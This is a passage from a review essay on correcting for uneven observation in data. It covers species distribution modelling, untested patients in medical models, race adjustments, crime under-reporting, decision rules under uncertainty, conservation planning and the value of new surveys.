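| Neural network, all records | 83.3% | 82.3% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| + thinning to 1 km cells | 84.0% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| + sample of 1,000 cells per species | 84.2% | 84.9% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 83.5% |
| + larger network | 84.5% | 85.0% | 82.1% | 87.1% | 83.9% |
| + target-group points only, species weights | 85.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 87.9% | 84.9% |
| Random forests | 85.9% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 87.7% | 85.0% |

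Thinning improved predictions for species in little-visited ranges and slightly worsened them for species in well-visited ones, as expected if it discards useful records where survey effort is already good. Some of the gain, however, comes from removing contradictions in the training data. In a network that learns all species together, a sighting of one plant serves as a background point for others, so unthinned data can mark the same cell as both suitable and unsuitable for a species.

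The choice of background points mattered most. With the larger network and no species weights, random points gave 80.1%, a mix of random and target-group points 84.5%, and target-group points alone 85.5%. The first row of the table already used the mix, so it understates what target-group points contribute. A larger network added only about 0.2 percentage points. A team with limited time should therefore improve its background points before trying a larger network.

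After correction, the network and the random forests differed by at most half a point in any of the four groups. Random forests did better across the little-visited tropics. Score differences between columns are weak evidence of map quality because AUC also depends on how easy a species' absences are to predict, so the table does not show that rarely recorded plants have better maps.

SAGE's own coverage is also uneven, with denser plots in Europe, Australia and the United States than in the tropics. The benchmark includes only species with at least 30 occurrences in the test data, so it leaves out plants that botanists almost never find in plots. Its results are strong evidence that corrections help with moderately known plants, but weaker evidence about the least known.

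### When a good correction looks bad

Most modelers have no independent plots and test a model on sightings they held back from training. Wightman, Eckert and colleagues (2025) showed in *Where Climate Change and Sampling Bias Collide* that this can be badly misleading. They modeled 698 land vertebrates in Canada, where records cover only 18% of combinations of temperature and rainfall, compared with 62% in the United States. They tested each correction on held-back sightings, species lists from national parks and expert range maps.

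The table's first three columns give standardized scores relative to no correction, and higher scores are better. The last two columns give the average predicted number of species per cell and the predicted change in that average by 2080 under severe warming.

| Correction | Held-back sightings | Park lists | Range maps | Species per cell now | Change by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.7 | +94% |
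| Target-group points | −0.81 | +0.44 | +0.58 | 46.3 | −20% |
| Effort as an input | −0.42 | +0.55 | +0.74 | 126.8 | −44% |

Both corrections looked harmful when tested on held-back sightings, which is the usual test. Those sightings come from the same well-visited places as the training data, so a model scores worse for correctly predicting a species where nobody has looked. Both corrections helped on the two independent tests, so a modeler who used only the usual test would have kept the uncorrected model, which was the worst.

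Thinning alone was not enough, because it placed the northern limit of suitable black bear habitat hundreds of kilometers south of the bear's known range edge, even in the west, where it did best. Using observation effort as an input matched the range better but also predicted moderately suitable habitat well beyond that edge.

The predicted number of species per cell also differed by a factor of 2.7 between corrections, and the sign of the predicted change by 2080 depended on whether the team applied any correction. The version with the best independent scores predicted almost as many species in the far north as in the south, which Wightman and colleagues call unrealistic. This may be partly because they had set effort to its maximum everywhere, which El-Gabbas warns against. A correction can therefore score better than the alternatives and still give numbers that a planner should not use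 as they stand.

### Untested patients who count as healthy

Many medical models learn from test results and treat untested patients as healthy. The training data then label patients as ill if they are ill and were tested, and as healthy otherwise.

Dividing the recorded illness rate by the testing rate can move the estimate further from the true rate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients are both 10% ill. In the first group, doctors test 80% of patients roughly at random and find 80 cases. The recorded rate is 8%, and dividing by 0.8 correctly gives 10%. In the second group, doctors test only 40% but pick patients who are more likely to be ill, and they find 70 of the 100 ill patients. The recorded rate is 7%, and dividing by 0.4 gives 17.5%. The right divisor is the share of ill patients whom doctors tested, 70%, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many of the untested patients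 are ill.

The analyst can still estimate the true rate if the records contain the information doctors used to decide whom to test. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in the second group had a fever. Doctors tested all 200 and found 60 cases. They also tested 200 of the 800 patients without a fever and found 10. The rates are 30% with a fever and 5% without, and applying them to all 1,000 patients gives 60 + 40 = 100 cases, or 10%. The method fails if the doctors reacted to something nobody wrote down, such as a patient's pallor. It also fails if they tested nobody without a fever, because the data contain no test results for those 800 patients.

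### When undertesting distorts a model

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) distinguishes disparate censorship, in which doctors test one group less often than another, from undertesting, in which they test one group less often among patients with the same risk. Comparing only testing rates can confuse the two, because a healthier group may need fewer tests, and a sicker group may be undertested even if it is tested as often as another.

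The team worked out when undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. It causes no gap in accuracy if the groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same link between symptoms and illness. If one group is at higher risk, undertesting that group causes a gap, but undertesting the lower-risk group causes almost none. In a simulation, the gap in AUC stayed within one percentage point even when doctors missed nearly all of the lower-risk group's cases, because the model could learn the symptoms from the higher-risk group.

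A gap also appears when the disease looks different in the two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men, and doctors choose whom to test based on the wrong signs. There is no gap if the cases they miss are always the lowest-risk ones in each group, because the order of patients then stays the same. These results assume that tests are perfect and that the recorded features fully determine who is ill. They also cover only how well the model ranks patients, and undiagnosed illness harms the people who have it even when the model ranks others well.

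Chang and colleagues compared rates of nine common tests in about 418,000 admissions to a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to get seven of them, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. This establishes disparate censorship but not undertesting, because the patients may have had different illnesses. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring undertesting by matching Black and White emergency patients at two teaching hospitals on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. This design can still miss undertesting if nurses give one group lower triage scores than equally ill patients in the other.

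### Estimating illness in the untested

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction that works in four steps:

1. Train a model of illness on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of getting a test, using the patient's features and group.
3. Keep the real result for every tested patient, and give every untested patient the first model's estimate as a provisional label.
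4. Retrain the first model to match these labels, and also to make its estimate × the chance of a test match what the records show. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The second requirement in step 4 repeats the shared equation, which counts a missing diagnosis as evidence of health only when doctors would probably have tested the patient. It therefore lowers an untested patient's estimate if doctors usually test similar patients, and barely changes it if they rarely do.

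The method assumes that illness depends on the recorded features and not on the group, and that among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to test is unrelated to illness. Pallor that prompts doctors to test but goes unrecorded would violate the second assumption. No pattern in the recorded data would reveal this, so a hospital can detect it only by testing some patients whom doctors would not otherwise test.

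In one simulated setting, doctors tested a quarter of patients and tested the healthier group twice as often. Treating the untested as healthy gave a median AUC of 65.7%. The correction reached 78.7%, but a model trained only on tested patients did better, at 81.5%. Across different simulated diseases, however, the correction's AUC never fell below 76.8%, while the tested-only model's fell as low as 62.3%. The correction's accuracy also differed less between the groups. No method closed the gap between groups when doctors tested very few patients, and the tested-only model was enough when they tested most.

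Chang and Wiens then used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had been given a blood culture to test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They hid results according to testing rules they invented, then tried to recover them. In the setting they highlight, the correction had a median AUC of 62.0%, close to the 63.3% of a model trained on all the true labels. The correction therefore recovered most of the lost performance, but even the model trained on all the true labels was a weak predictor. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients than the correction did, though one of the three ranked patients worse than chance.

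### Using race to correct for poorer records

A model's inputs can also be recorded unevenly. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a model of colorectal cancer risk that uses family history, which medical records capture less reliably for some racial groups than for others. Adding race to the model made its predictions more accurate and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

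When family histories are recorded less completely for one group than another, including the group in a model can correct its average risk estimates. Suppose 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have a family history of a disease. Their risk is 4%, and everyone else's is 1%. The records capture every family history in group A but only half of those in group B. Among people with no recorded history, the true risk is 1% in A and 1.33% in B, where one in nine has an unrecorded history. A model that ignores the group estimates a 1.18% risk for all of them, which is too high for A and too low for B. A model that includes the group gets both averages right.

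But the second model still cannot identify which people in B have the missing history. It raises everyone's estimate a little, although one in nine people should have a much higher estimate. Asking patients again about their relatives would identify those patients and make the adjustment unnecessary.

Race adjustments have a bad record in medicine. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula that raised estimated kidney function by about 16% for Black patients, based on the conjecture that they had more muscle. The higher estimates made these patients look healthier, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that medical societies have been removing race from such formulas, including the American Thoracic Society, whose panel decided in 2023 against using it to interpret lung tests. *To which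 reference class do you belong?* (2024) adds the statistical objection that nobody can correct properly for a group without enough data on it.

The first objection does not apply equally to both models, because the kidney formula relied on a biological claim while the cancer model compensates for a fault in the records. The statistical objection applies equally to both. A correction for record quality also depends on the records used to estimate it. If a clinic starts taking careful family histories from everyone, the old adjustment will overstate risk in group B. Developers who use race to correct for record quality should show that the quality differs, measure the difference where the model will run, and drop the adjustment once the records improve. If the system records whether patients were asked about family history, that field is a better input than race because it identifies the fault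 directly.

### A crime model that allows for under-reporting

Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, built the shared equation into a neural network:

reported crimes = true crimes × reporting rate.

One branch of the network estimates the true number of crimes in each census tract from past records and from mobile phone data on where people travel. The other estimates the reporting rate from local conditions, such as poverty and unemployment for property crime. The network is trained so that the product of the two estimates matches the number of reported crimes. To make a prediction, it uses only the first branch and flags tracts where estimated crime is above the city's average.

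Wu and Frias-Martinez tested the model on the last five months of 2020 in Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. They compared it with a similar network that had no reporting branch, using four measures of fairness and three minority groups. The new model narrowed the gap between minority and White residents by more than 5% in 69% of the property crime comparisons and 85% of the violent crime comparisons. Its accuracy fell in seven of the eight combinations of city and crime type and stayed the same in the other. For property crime in Minneapolis, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed crimes and false alarms, fell from 0.54 to 0.44.

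The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, they could measure accuracy only against reported crimes. If the model correctly flagged a tract with much unreported crime, that would count as a false alarm. The held-back sightings in Canada posed the same problem, but this study had no equivalent of the park lists that resolved it there.

The fairness results also don't show that the model found the true crimes. The data include no measure of reporting, so the model can separate the two branches only if poverty and the other local conditions affect reporting but not crime itself. If poverty also raises crime, the network can attribute the extra records from a poor tract to unusually good reporting and lower its estimate of true crime there. The past records used in the first branch are also incomplete.

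The direction of the change also raises doubt. The paper attributes much of the gain in fairness to fewer minority residents living in flagged tracts. But it presents under-reporting as a problem in disadvantaged areas, where a successful correction would tend to raise crime estimates. Fewer flags may be desirable if patrols bring unnecessary stops, but that is a different goal from estimating crime correctly. A local victimization survey could supply the missing reporting rates, although in the Bogotá simulation, even correct district rates left errors within districts.

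### Better estimates and better decisions

The evidence is strongest for wildlife, because botanists and park staff have made complete lists that modelers can test their estimates against. In health care, researchers can hide known results and try to recover them, which tests a method against the kinds of undertesting they think to simulate. No one has a complete list of crimes. How far to trust a correction therefore depends more on whether independent observations exist to test it than on how sophisticated the model is.

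None of these studies showed that a correction led to better decisions. Zink and colleagues came closest, since changing who counts as high-risk can change who gets screened, but their finding is about predictions, not patients' later health. SAGE scores maps but doesn't choose any land. Wightman and colleagues note that some conservation plans can withstand disagreement between maps, so a better map may not change them.

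A higher AUC may also fail to improve the choice of reserves, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks places for one species. Suppose a model gives two cells values of 0.8 and 0.4. Squaring the values gives 0.64 and 0.16, which leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged. Zonation, however, uses each cell's share of the species' range. If these two cells were the whole range, squaring would raise the better cell's share from 67% to 80%, which can lead to different reserves.

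An extended degradation test could measure how correcting the data affects decisions. An analyst would take the records from a well-surveyed region, thin them in the pattern of the real gaps, correct the thinned data, and run the optimizer on the full, thinned and corrected versions. The correction has improved the decision if, according to the full records, the plan from the corrected data protects more species than the plan from the thinned data at the same cost. A hospital could do the same with patients who have all taken a test, by hiding some results and counting how many ill people each version of the model selects for care.

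## Choosing a decision rule that allows for missing data

Correcting for uneven observation often leaves a range of possible values. In the two-region example, region A is worth 100 and the records show 36 for region B. Suppose the planner believes B's coverage is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. B is then worth either 120 or 72, and the planner cannot tell which from the existing records.

Economists call such a value partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a set of possibilities but not to a single number. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that analysts should keep the whole set and choose a rule for deciding with it, instead of picking one convenient assumption. He describes three rules. Expected value averages each option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Maximin picks the option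 with the best worst-case outcome. Minimax regret measures how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall.

If the planner can fund only one region, all three rules choose A:

| Measure | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 96 |
| Worst case | 100 | 72 |
| Largest regret | 20 | 28 |

The correction raised B's estimated value from 36 to an average of 96. B still gets nothing, even though it has an even chance of being the better region.

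Each rule switches from A to B under different conditions. Expected value favors B once the probability that B is worth 120 exceeds 58%. The worst-case rule selects A as long as the planner cannot rule out a value of 72, however unlikely it is. Planners can almost never rule out that an unsurveyed region is a poor choice, so those who follow this rule will almost never fund one. Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it depends on B's highest possible value as well as its lowest. If the highest were 130 instead of 120, the rule would select B, even if 130 were very unlikely.

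### Dividing the budget

B does much better if the planner can split the money. Suppose again that returns grow with the square root of spending. The table compares the split based on raw records with the splits that the three rules recommend:

| Basis for the split | B's share | Yield if B is worth 120 | Yield if B is worth 72 | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 14% | 137.4 | 119.6 | 128.5 |
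| Worst case | 34% | 151.3 | 123.2 | 137.2 |
| Minimax regret | 47% | 155.1 | 122.1 | 138.6 |
| Expected value | 48% | 155.2 | 122.0 | 138.6 |

Even the worst-case rule more than doubles B's share, because the first dollars spent on a region bring the highest returns. Correcting for coverage matters more here than the choice of rule. Using any of the rules instead of the raw records adds about 9 or 10 to the average yield, while the rules differ from each other by less than 2.

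This result depends on diminishing returns. If each additional dollar yields as much as the last, expected value and the worst-case rule put the whole budget into A, but minimax regret still divides it. In Manski's formula, B's share is the most the planner could lose by choosing A, divided by the sum of that loss and the most the planner could lose by choosing B. Here that is 20/(20 + 28), or 42%. Dividing the budget this way lowers the largest possible regret from 20 to about 12 and the average yield from 100 to 98.3. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes the rule doing the same when outcome data are missing, giving each of two treatments a share unless one is better whatever the missing data might show.

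However, minimax regret can favor a place because little is known about it. If an unsurveyed valley could be worth anything from 0 to 200, the formula gives it half the budget. If the planner raises the upper limit to 300, the valley's share rises to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about it. A planner who uses this rule therefore has to justify the upper limit as carefully as any other estimate.

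### Penalties for uncertain places

Zonation users can deduct uncertainty from a map before ranking the land. Kujala, Moilanen and colleagues (2013), in *Conservation Planning with Uncertain Climate Change Projections*, did this for European amphibians and reptiles, using four kinds of species distribution model. For each species and map cell, they calculated

discounted value = average prediction − α × standard deviation between models,

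with negative results set to zero and α set to 1 in the main analysis. Suppose the models give a well-studied cell an average of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a poorly studied cell an average of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The discounted values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the poorly studied cell drops behind.

The team wanted to balance species' present ranges against forecasts for 2080. This caution makes sense when a wrong forecast would divert money from species that need protection now. *30×30 biodiversity gains rely on national coordination* takes a similar approach in Canada, giving the lowest weight to cells that a species might occupy only in the future. But like the margin-of-error rule described earlier, the penalty leads to further neglect of places with few records.

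The penalty can also miss errors that the models share. Models trained on the same roadside records may all predict that a species is absent from an unvisited valley, so the standard deviation is small and a false absence looks certain. Kujala and colleagues also set a species' present value to zero in every cell where an atlas had no observation of it, which is much safer in Europe than in countries with few surveyors. Planners can check the effect of a penalty by running the program with α at 0 and at 1 and listing the poorly surveyed places that lose priority.

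### Well-known species as stand-ins

All these rules need at least a range of values for each option. Manski notes that decision theory leaves out possibilities the decision-maker has not thought to list. Planners have no map for most species, so they commonly plan for well-known ones instead, hoping that the same land will shelter the others.

Delso, Fajardo and Muñoz (2021), in *Protected area networks do not represent unseen biodiversity*, checked how well existing reserves cover 3,006 arthropod species. They picked 1,002 species in each of three countries, split equally among three orders: beetles; butterflies and moths; and bees, wasps, ants and their relatives. They modelled each species' distribution and set a target for the share of its range that reserves should hold, from 5% for the most widespread species to 80% for those with the smallest ranges.

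| Measure | Costa Rica | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in reserves | 28% | 14% | 13% |
| Species that met their target | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Expansion of reserves needed to meet all targets | 26% | 46% | 30% |
| Overlap between the best areas for these species and existing reserves | 50% | 20% | 9% |

About 40% of the species missed their targets. Most of these had at least half the protection they needed by the paper's own definitions, although the paper at one point describes them as not represented at all. About 15% of all the species had less than half. Beetles did worst in every country.

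The study by Delso and colleagues is good evidence that existing reserves leave gaps for insects, but only indirect evidence about stand-ins. Governments created many of the reserves for their scenery or because nobody wanted the land, not to represent birds or mammals. Delso and colleagues did not run the same test on well-known species. They cite studies in which reserves failed to cover 25% of mammals in Costa Rica and 18% in Mexico, but the Costa Rican study used different targets. They also left out any insect with fewer than 15 distinct records, and the least recorded insects may be worse off.

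Sayer, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction*, tested stand-ins directly. They selected land for threatened land vertebrates and counted how well it covered threatened freshwater fishes, crustaceans and dragonflies. Their measure builds on a score that Albuquerque and Beier (2015), in *Rarity-Weighted Richness*, give as

(S − R) / (O − R),

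where S is the number of target species in the sites chosen for the stand-in, R the average number in the same number of random sites, and O the highest number possible. If random sites hold 40 species, the best sites hold 90 and the stand-in's sites hold 73, the score is 33/50, or 0.66. A score of zero means that the stand-in is no better than chance.

The team set priorities in two ways. One favored places with many threatened species that have small ranges, and the other favored the core areas of the species with the smallest ranges.

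| Stand-in | Many species with small ranges | Species with the smallest ranges |
|---|---|---|
| All land vertebrates | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Mammals | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Reptiles | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Birds | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Amphibians | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Water stress or nitrogen pollution | Below 0 | Below 0 |

Using several groups together worked better than using any one alone, and every group did worse for the species with the smallest ranges. These scores are high compared with those from 464 earlier tests, which had a median of 0.12. One reason may be that more than a quarter of threatened land vertebrates depend on wetlands.

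The map cells were about 50 km wide, so a good score does not show that a particular reserve will work. A forest reserve for birds may share a cell with a spring where a rare crayfish lives, yet not include the spring. Even in the protea experiment, where all the species belonged to one plant family, sites selected for other plants contained very few of the species missing from the thinned data.

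*The role of scale in designing protected area systems* (Kendall, Klein and Possingham, 2015) points out that researchers can test stand-ins only on species whose ranges they know, and that the unknown species tend to be rarer, smaller and better hidden. Planners who rely on stand-ins should therefore use several unrelated groups and treat a good score as an upper estimate.

### Targets for types of environment

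Planners can also do without species records and require the network to include a share of every type of environment, such as 20% of each combination of soil and climate. Satellites and weather stations cover remote valleys as well as roadsides, so maps of soil and climate avoid much of the bias in species records.

*A review of selection-based tests of abiotic surrogates for species representation* gathered 622 tests from 19 study areas. In 43% of the tests, sites chosen by their environmental conditions held more species than the same number of random sites. The average improvement was modest, at about 8%, though it was 21% for plants. A method that spreads sites across the full range of environmental conditions is more promising, with a median improvement of 42%, but the review calls for more testing.

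The choice of environmental variable matters. In the freshwater study, water stress and nitrogen levels did worse than random selection, perhaps because they describe the pressure on a river more than what lives in it. Before setting targets for a variable, a planner should check that it predicts the presence of at least some well-surveyed species.

### Spreading reserves evenly

Kendall and colleagues asked how to protect a species when planners know nothing about where it lives. In most of their simulations, reserves covered 20% of the region, and a species counted as protected if at least 10% of its range was inside them.

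The chance of success depends on the size of each reserve compared with the species' range. If the planner picks a fifth of all planning units at random from a very large number, a species that lives in only one unit has a 20% chance of protection. If the target is to protect 10% of each species' range, a species with ten units needs at least one to be a reserve, which has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of happening. A species with 100 units needs at least ten, and the chance rises to 99.8%. Smaller reserves help because they divide the same range into more units. Protecting more of the region than the target requires also helps. If reserves covered only 10% of the region, the species with 100 units would have a chance of about 55%.

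Even spacing improves the odds further, because random placement leaves some large gaps that can contain a species' whole range. The team tested this on the ranges of 1,281 African mammal species, without using those ranges to place the reserves. It divided the continent into 1,485 blocks and reserved a fifth of each. Across a wide span of range sizes, species were more likely to reach the 10% target than under random placement.

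Evenly spaced reserves did at least as well as reserves chosen to include 20% of each land-cover type in each ecological region. The environmental targets may therefore have worked mainly by spreading the reserves out. Kendall and colleagues cite a similar finding from the Great Barrier Reef, where simple geographic subregions would have been as effective as the ecological regions planners used at protecting features unknown at the time.

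When the team kept the rule of a fifth per block but chose the land with the lowest agricultural value, the advantage disappeared, and the results were about as good as random placement across the continent. Some species then had no chance of reaching the target, presumably because they lived on good farmland, which a planner who minimizes cost will avoid in every block.

The team recommends protecting about twice the share of land that each species needs, making each reserve ten to a hundred times smaller than the ranges of the unmapped species, and spacing the reserves evenly. Doubling the protected area is expensive, and small reserves do not suit animals that roam widely. A few large reserves for those animals would add to the total area, because they cover too few species with small ranges to replace the small reserves. The simulations did not account for the harm that fragmentation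 can do. The rule is therefore most useful in regions with hardly any records, or for spacing some of a network's reserves while the rest are chosen to protect known species.

### Species listed as Data Deficient

The Red List has a category called Data Deficient for species with too little data for assessors to judge their extinction risk. It contained 16,355 of 112,432 assessed species, or about 15%, according to *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring*. A planner who gives extra weight only to species listed as threatened treats all of these as safe.

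In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) trained a machine learning model on 28,363 species with a known status, using features such as range size and human pressures within the range. The model classified 56% of 7,699 Data Deficient species as threatened, compared with 28% of species with enough data. It classified 85% of Data Deficient amphibians as threatened.

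A later update of the Red List gave a status to 123 of the Data Deficient species. The model had classified 94 of them (76%) correctly. It had predicted a total of 63 threatened species, and the update listed 62, because the model's errors in the two directions almost canceled out. This supports using the model for groups of species more than for single ones, although the species that assessors reclassified may not be typical. Among species with a known status that were held back from training, only 60% of the marine species that the model flagged as threatened were in fact threatened, and 67% of the non-marine species.

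Other methods give much lower figures. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* classifies 29% of Data Deficient reptiles as threatened, while Borgelt and colleagues put the share at 59%. For mammals, *Applying habitat and population‐density models to land‐cover time series* gives 22%, compared with 61% from the machine learning model. The habitat models matched earlier predictions for only 57% of Data Deficient mammals. There is strong evidence that many of these species are threatened, but the proportion is very uncertain.

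One solution is to report a range. Sayer and colleagues calculated that between 18% and 42% of freshwater species in the groups they studied are threatened, depending on how many of the Data Deficient species are threatened. Their best estimate was 24%. But an optimizer needs a single weight for each species. If threatened species have a weight of 1 and safe ones a weight of 0, a species with a 40% chance of being threatened should get 0.4. Given the disagreement over reptiles, a planner could run the optimizer with weights of 0.3 and 0.6 for Data Deficient reptiles and see whether the plan changes.

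The assumption made about missing data may not change the results much. *A global assessment of the drivers of threatened terrestrial species richness* counted none, half or all of the Data Deficient species as threatened and obtained similar results each time. But it modeled what explains global patterns, and regional priorities could be more sensitive to the assumption. Borgelt and colleagues found that including Data Deficient species raised the average predicted risk by 10% to 20% across much of Central and South America.

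Extra weight can also worsen the false irreplaceability described earlier. With a weight of 0.4, a frog recorded in only one map cell adds as much to that cell's value in Zonation as a threatened species with 40% of its range there, even if the frog also lives in ten unvisited valleys. Planners should therefore map where these species could plausibly live before giving them more weight.

### Minimum allocations in health care and policing

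Health systems face a similar problem when they divide money between regions according to past use of services, because groups that see doctors too rarely appear to need less. *How are population-based funding formulae for healthcare composed?* compared seven funding formulas in 2013 and found that four adjusted for unmet need:

| Health system | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| New South Wales | Aboriginal and homeless people count 2.5 times as much as others |
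| New Zealand | A fixed part of the budget follows the number of Māori, Pacific and deprived residents |
| Scotland | More money for areas with more circulatory disease |
| England | A tenth of the budget follows a measure of years lived without disability |

Such amounts are hard to set. In England, officials investigated unmet need extensively but could not establish how large the adjustment should be, so they chose a percentage. Suppose two areas share a budget of 1,000. The usual formula gives them 600 and 400, but a measure of poor health would give them 300 and 700. Officials cannot tell from records of past use whether it is right to set aside a tenth of the budget for the health measure, which would give the areas 570 and 430, or a fifth, which would give them 540 and 460.

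England still makes such an adjustment for unmet need and health inequalities, now based on avoidable mortality (NHS England, *Technical guide to formulae*, 2025). Deaths are a useful measure because officials record them even when the person rarely saw a doctor. In June 2025, the government told Parliament it would ask its advisory committee how regional funding could do more to reduce health inequalities (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 25th June 2025*, 2025). The size of the adjustment remains a political choice, though experts can advise on how to measure need.

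The comparison of the seven formulas describes how they work but does not test whether the adjustments improved health. It calls for research into whether any formula achieves its goals better than the others. To see whether extra funding reaches an under-recorded group, a health system should track testing and treatment rates as well as budgets.

A police department could set a similar minimum. In the Bogotá simulation, for example, it could reserve one of the 50 daily hot spots for each of the 19 districts and assign the other 31 by predicted crime. Choosing the reserved squares at random within each district would give every square a known chance of a patrol, which the correction for discovered crime requires. Since patrols can bring more stops, the department could instead guarantee each district time for victim support or investigating reported crimes.

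### The cost of a floor

A guaranteed minimum moves money away from documented need, which causes a real loss if the undercount is smaller than expected. In the earlier example with ten regions of each type, reserving five of the ten funded places for B raised the total from 1,000 to 1,100. But if each B region is worth 72 instead of 120, the same minimum lowers the total to 860. If the two values are equally likely, the minimum lowers the total by 20 on average. The planner also has to defend the decision, using only an estimate, to people in the A regions who lose funding despite their recorded needs.

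When the budget is divisible and returns diminish, a planner can set a floor with much less risk. In the square-root example, the raw records gave B 14%. If B is worth only 72, its best share is 34%, so any increase up to 34% improves the result under either value. Raising the floor further helps only if B is worth more than 72. To find the safe level, the planner can use the highest coverage that seems plausible for the under-recorded group, and can then argue openly about whether to go further. If that coverage is itself a guess and the actual coverage is higher, the floor may be too high.

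## Paying for new observations

The safe level for a floor depends on how well the records cover the neglected group. A survey could measure that coverage, which planners would otherwise have to guess, but the same money could pay for land or patient care. Planners can compare the two uses by calculating the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

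### What a survey is worth

In the two-region example, a planner who can fund only one region chooses A, worth 100, over B, which is equally likely to be worth 120 or 72. Now suppose a survey would reveal B's exact value. Half the time it would show 120 and the planner would switch to B. The other half it would show 72 and the planner would stay with A. The chosen region would be worth (120 + 100)/2 = 110 on average, so the survey is worth up to 10. In general, if V(a, s) is the value of action a when s is the true state of the world,

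value of perfect information = E[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ E[V(a, s)].

The first term averages the best choice in each state, and the second is the choice that is best on average.

Real surveys are sometimes wrong. If this one is right with probability q, a favorable result raises B's expected value to 72 + 48q, and the planner switches to B only if that value exceeds 100. When it does, the survey is worth 24q − 14, which is 5.2 at 80% accuracy. At 58% accuracy the survey is worth nothing, because B would stay below A even after a favorable result.

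A survey has no value for a decision if none of its possible results would change that decision, however much people learn from it. Suppose a third region, C, could be worth anything from 10 to 90. The planner is less certain about C than about B, but no survey result would make C worth more than A.

For the same reason, an optimizer that treats its records as exact never recommends a survey. If it takes B's recorded 36 as certain, there is only one possible state, so the two terms of the formula are equal and the survey's value is zero. Entering the corrected average of 96 as a single number has the same effect. The planner has to supply a wide enough range, because someone who wrongly believed that B could not exceed 90 would also calculate a value of zero.

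Surveys are worth much less when the planner can divide the budget. With the square-root returns used earlier, the best split yields 138.6 on average without a survey and 139.7 with a perfect one. The survey's value falls from 10 to about 1 because the planner already spends nearly half the money on B. Correcting the raw records added about 10 in that example, so it should come before a survey.

### Surveying within a budget

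Bennett, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *When to monitor and when to act*, extended the calculation to many sites and subtracted the cost of monitoring from the budget for protection. Suppose ten ponds each have an even chance of holding a rare frog, and the planner can afford to protect five. Without a survey, the five protected ponds will hold 2.5 frog populations on average. If an accurate survey of all ten costs as much as protecting one pond, the planner can protect four and will secure about 3.8 populations on average. If the survey costs as much as protecting three, the planner can protect only two and will secure about 2.0.

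A smaller survey is worthwhile even at the higher price. Checking three ponds leaves enough money to protect four. The planner protects every occupied pond among the three, chooses unchecked ponds for the rest of the four, and secures 2.75 populations on average.

*Combining species distribution models and value of information analysis for spatial allocation* applies this reasoning to buying land. For a single species, it was best to survey most of the land first if a survey was likely to find the species, and to act on current information if it was unlikely to. With several threatened species, surveying first was best in only 50% of cases, because many areas probably held at least one of them. Using this reasoning to choose which areas to survey protected more populations than surveying by default.

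### Where to look

A random sample gives every site a known chance of a visit, so it does not depend on guesses about where species live. *Mapping species richness using opportunistic samples* compared volunteers' records of mosses and their relatives in the Belgian province of Limburg with a randomized survey by experts. The volunteers had favored environmentally valuable sites close to home, and the two datasets produced very different maps of species numbers.

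Random visits can be wasteful because many go to places that people already know well. Adaptive sampling uses existing records to choose the next sites. The simplest version fills geographic gaps, such as an unvisited valley, or environmental ones, such as a soil type that nobody has sampled. Model-based versions select sites where predictions are uncertain, for example where several models give different predictions.

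*Adaptive sampling by citizen scientists improves species distribution model performance* (Mondain-Monval, Pocock and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on 50 simulated communities of 50 species each, modeled on British butterflies. The first round of records came from 20,000 of Britain's 216,774 one-kilometer squares, chosen to match where butterfly recorders go. The team then simulated new visits that followed the old pattern, filled gaps, or used one of four model-based rules. Every adaptive method improved the maps. The model-based rules performed about equally well, and better than gap-filling. The largest improvement came from raising the share of redirected visits from zero to 1%, so a recording scheme may not need most of its volunteers to change their habits.

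In *Bayesian adaptive design for citizen science data collection*, Savery and Luca compared fourteen ways to choose 5 to 50 new sites in a simulated Belgium. Model-based rules did better when there were many earlier records, while random and gap-filling designs were more stable when there were few. The model-based rules need good data, such as Britain's unusually good butterfly records, so a planner in a poorly recorded region should start with random or gap-filling visits and bring in a model later. Sampling where models disagree also misses any error the models share.

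These tests measured the accuracy of maps or models rather than the quality of decisions. Choosing survey sites by uncertainty would send surveyors to region C, although nothing they found there could change the plan. A planner can avoid this by choosing only among sites where a plausible result would change what the optimizer selects.

### Directing volunteers

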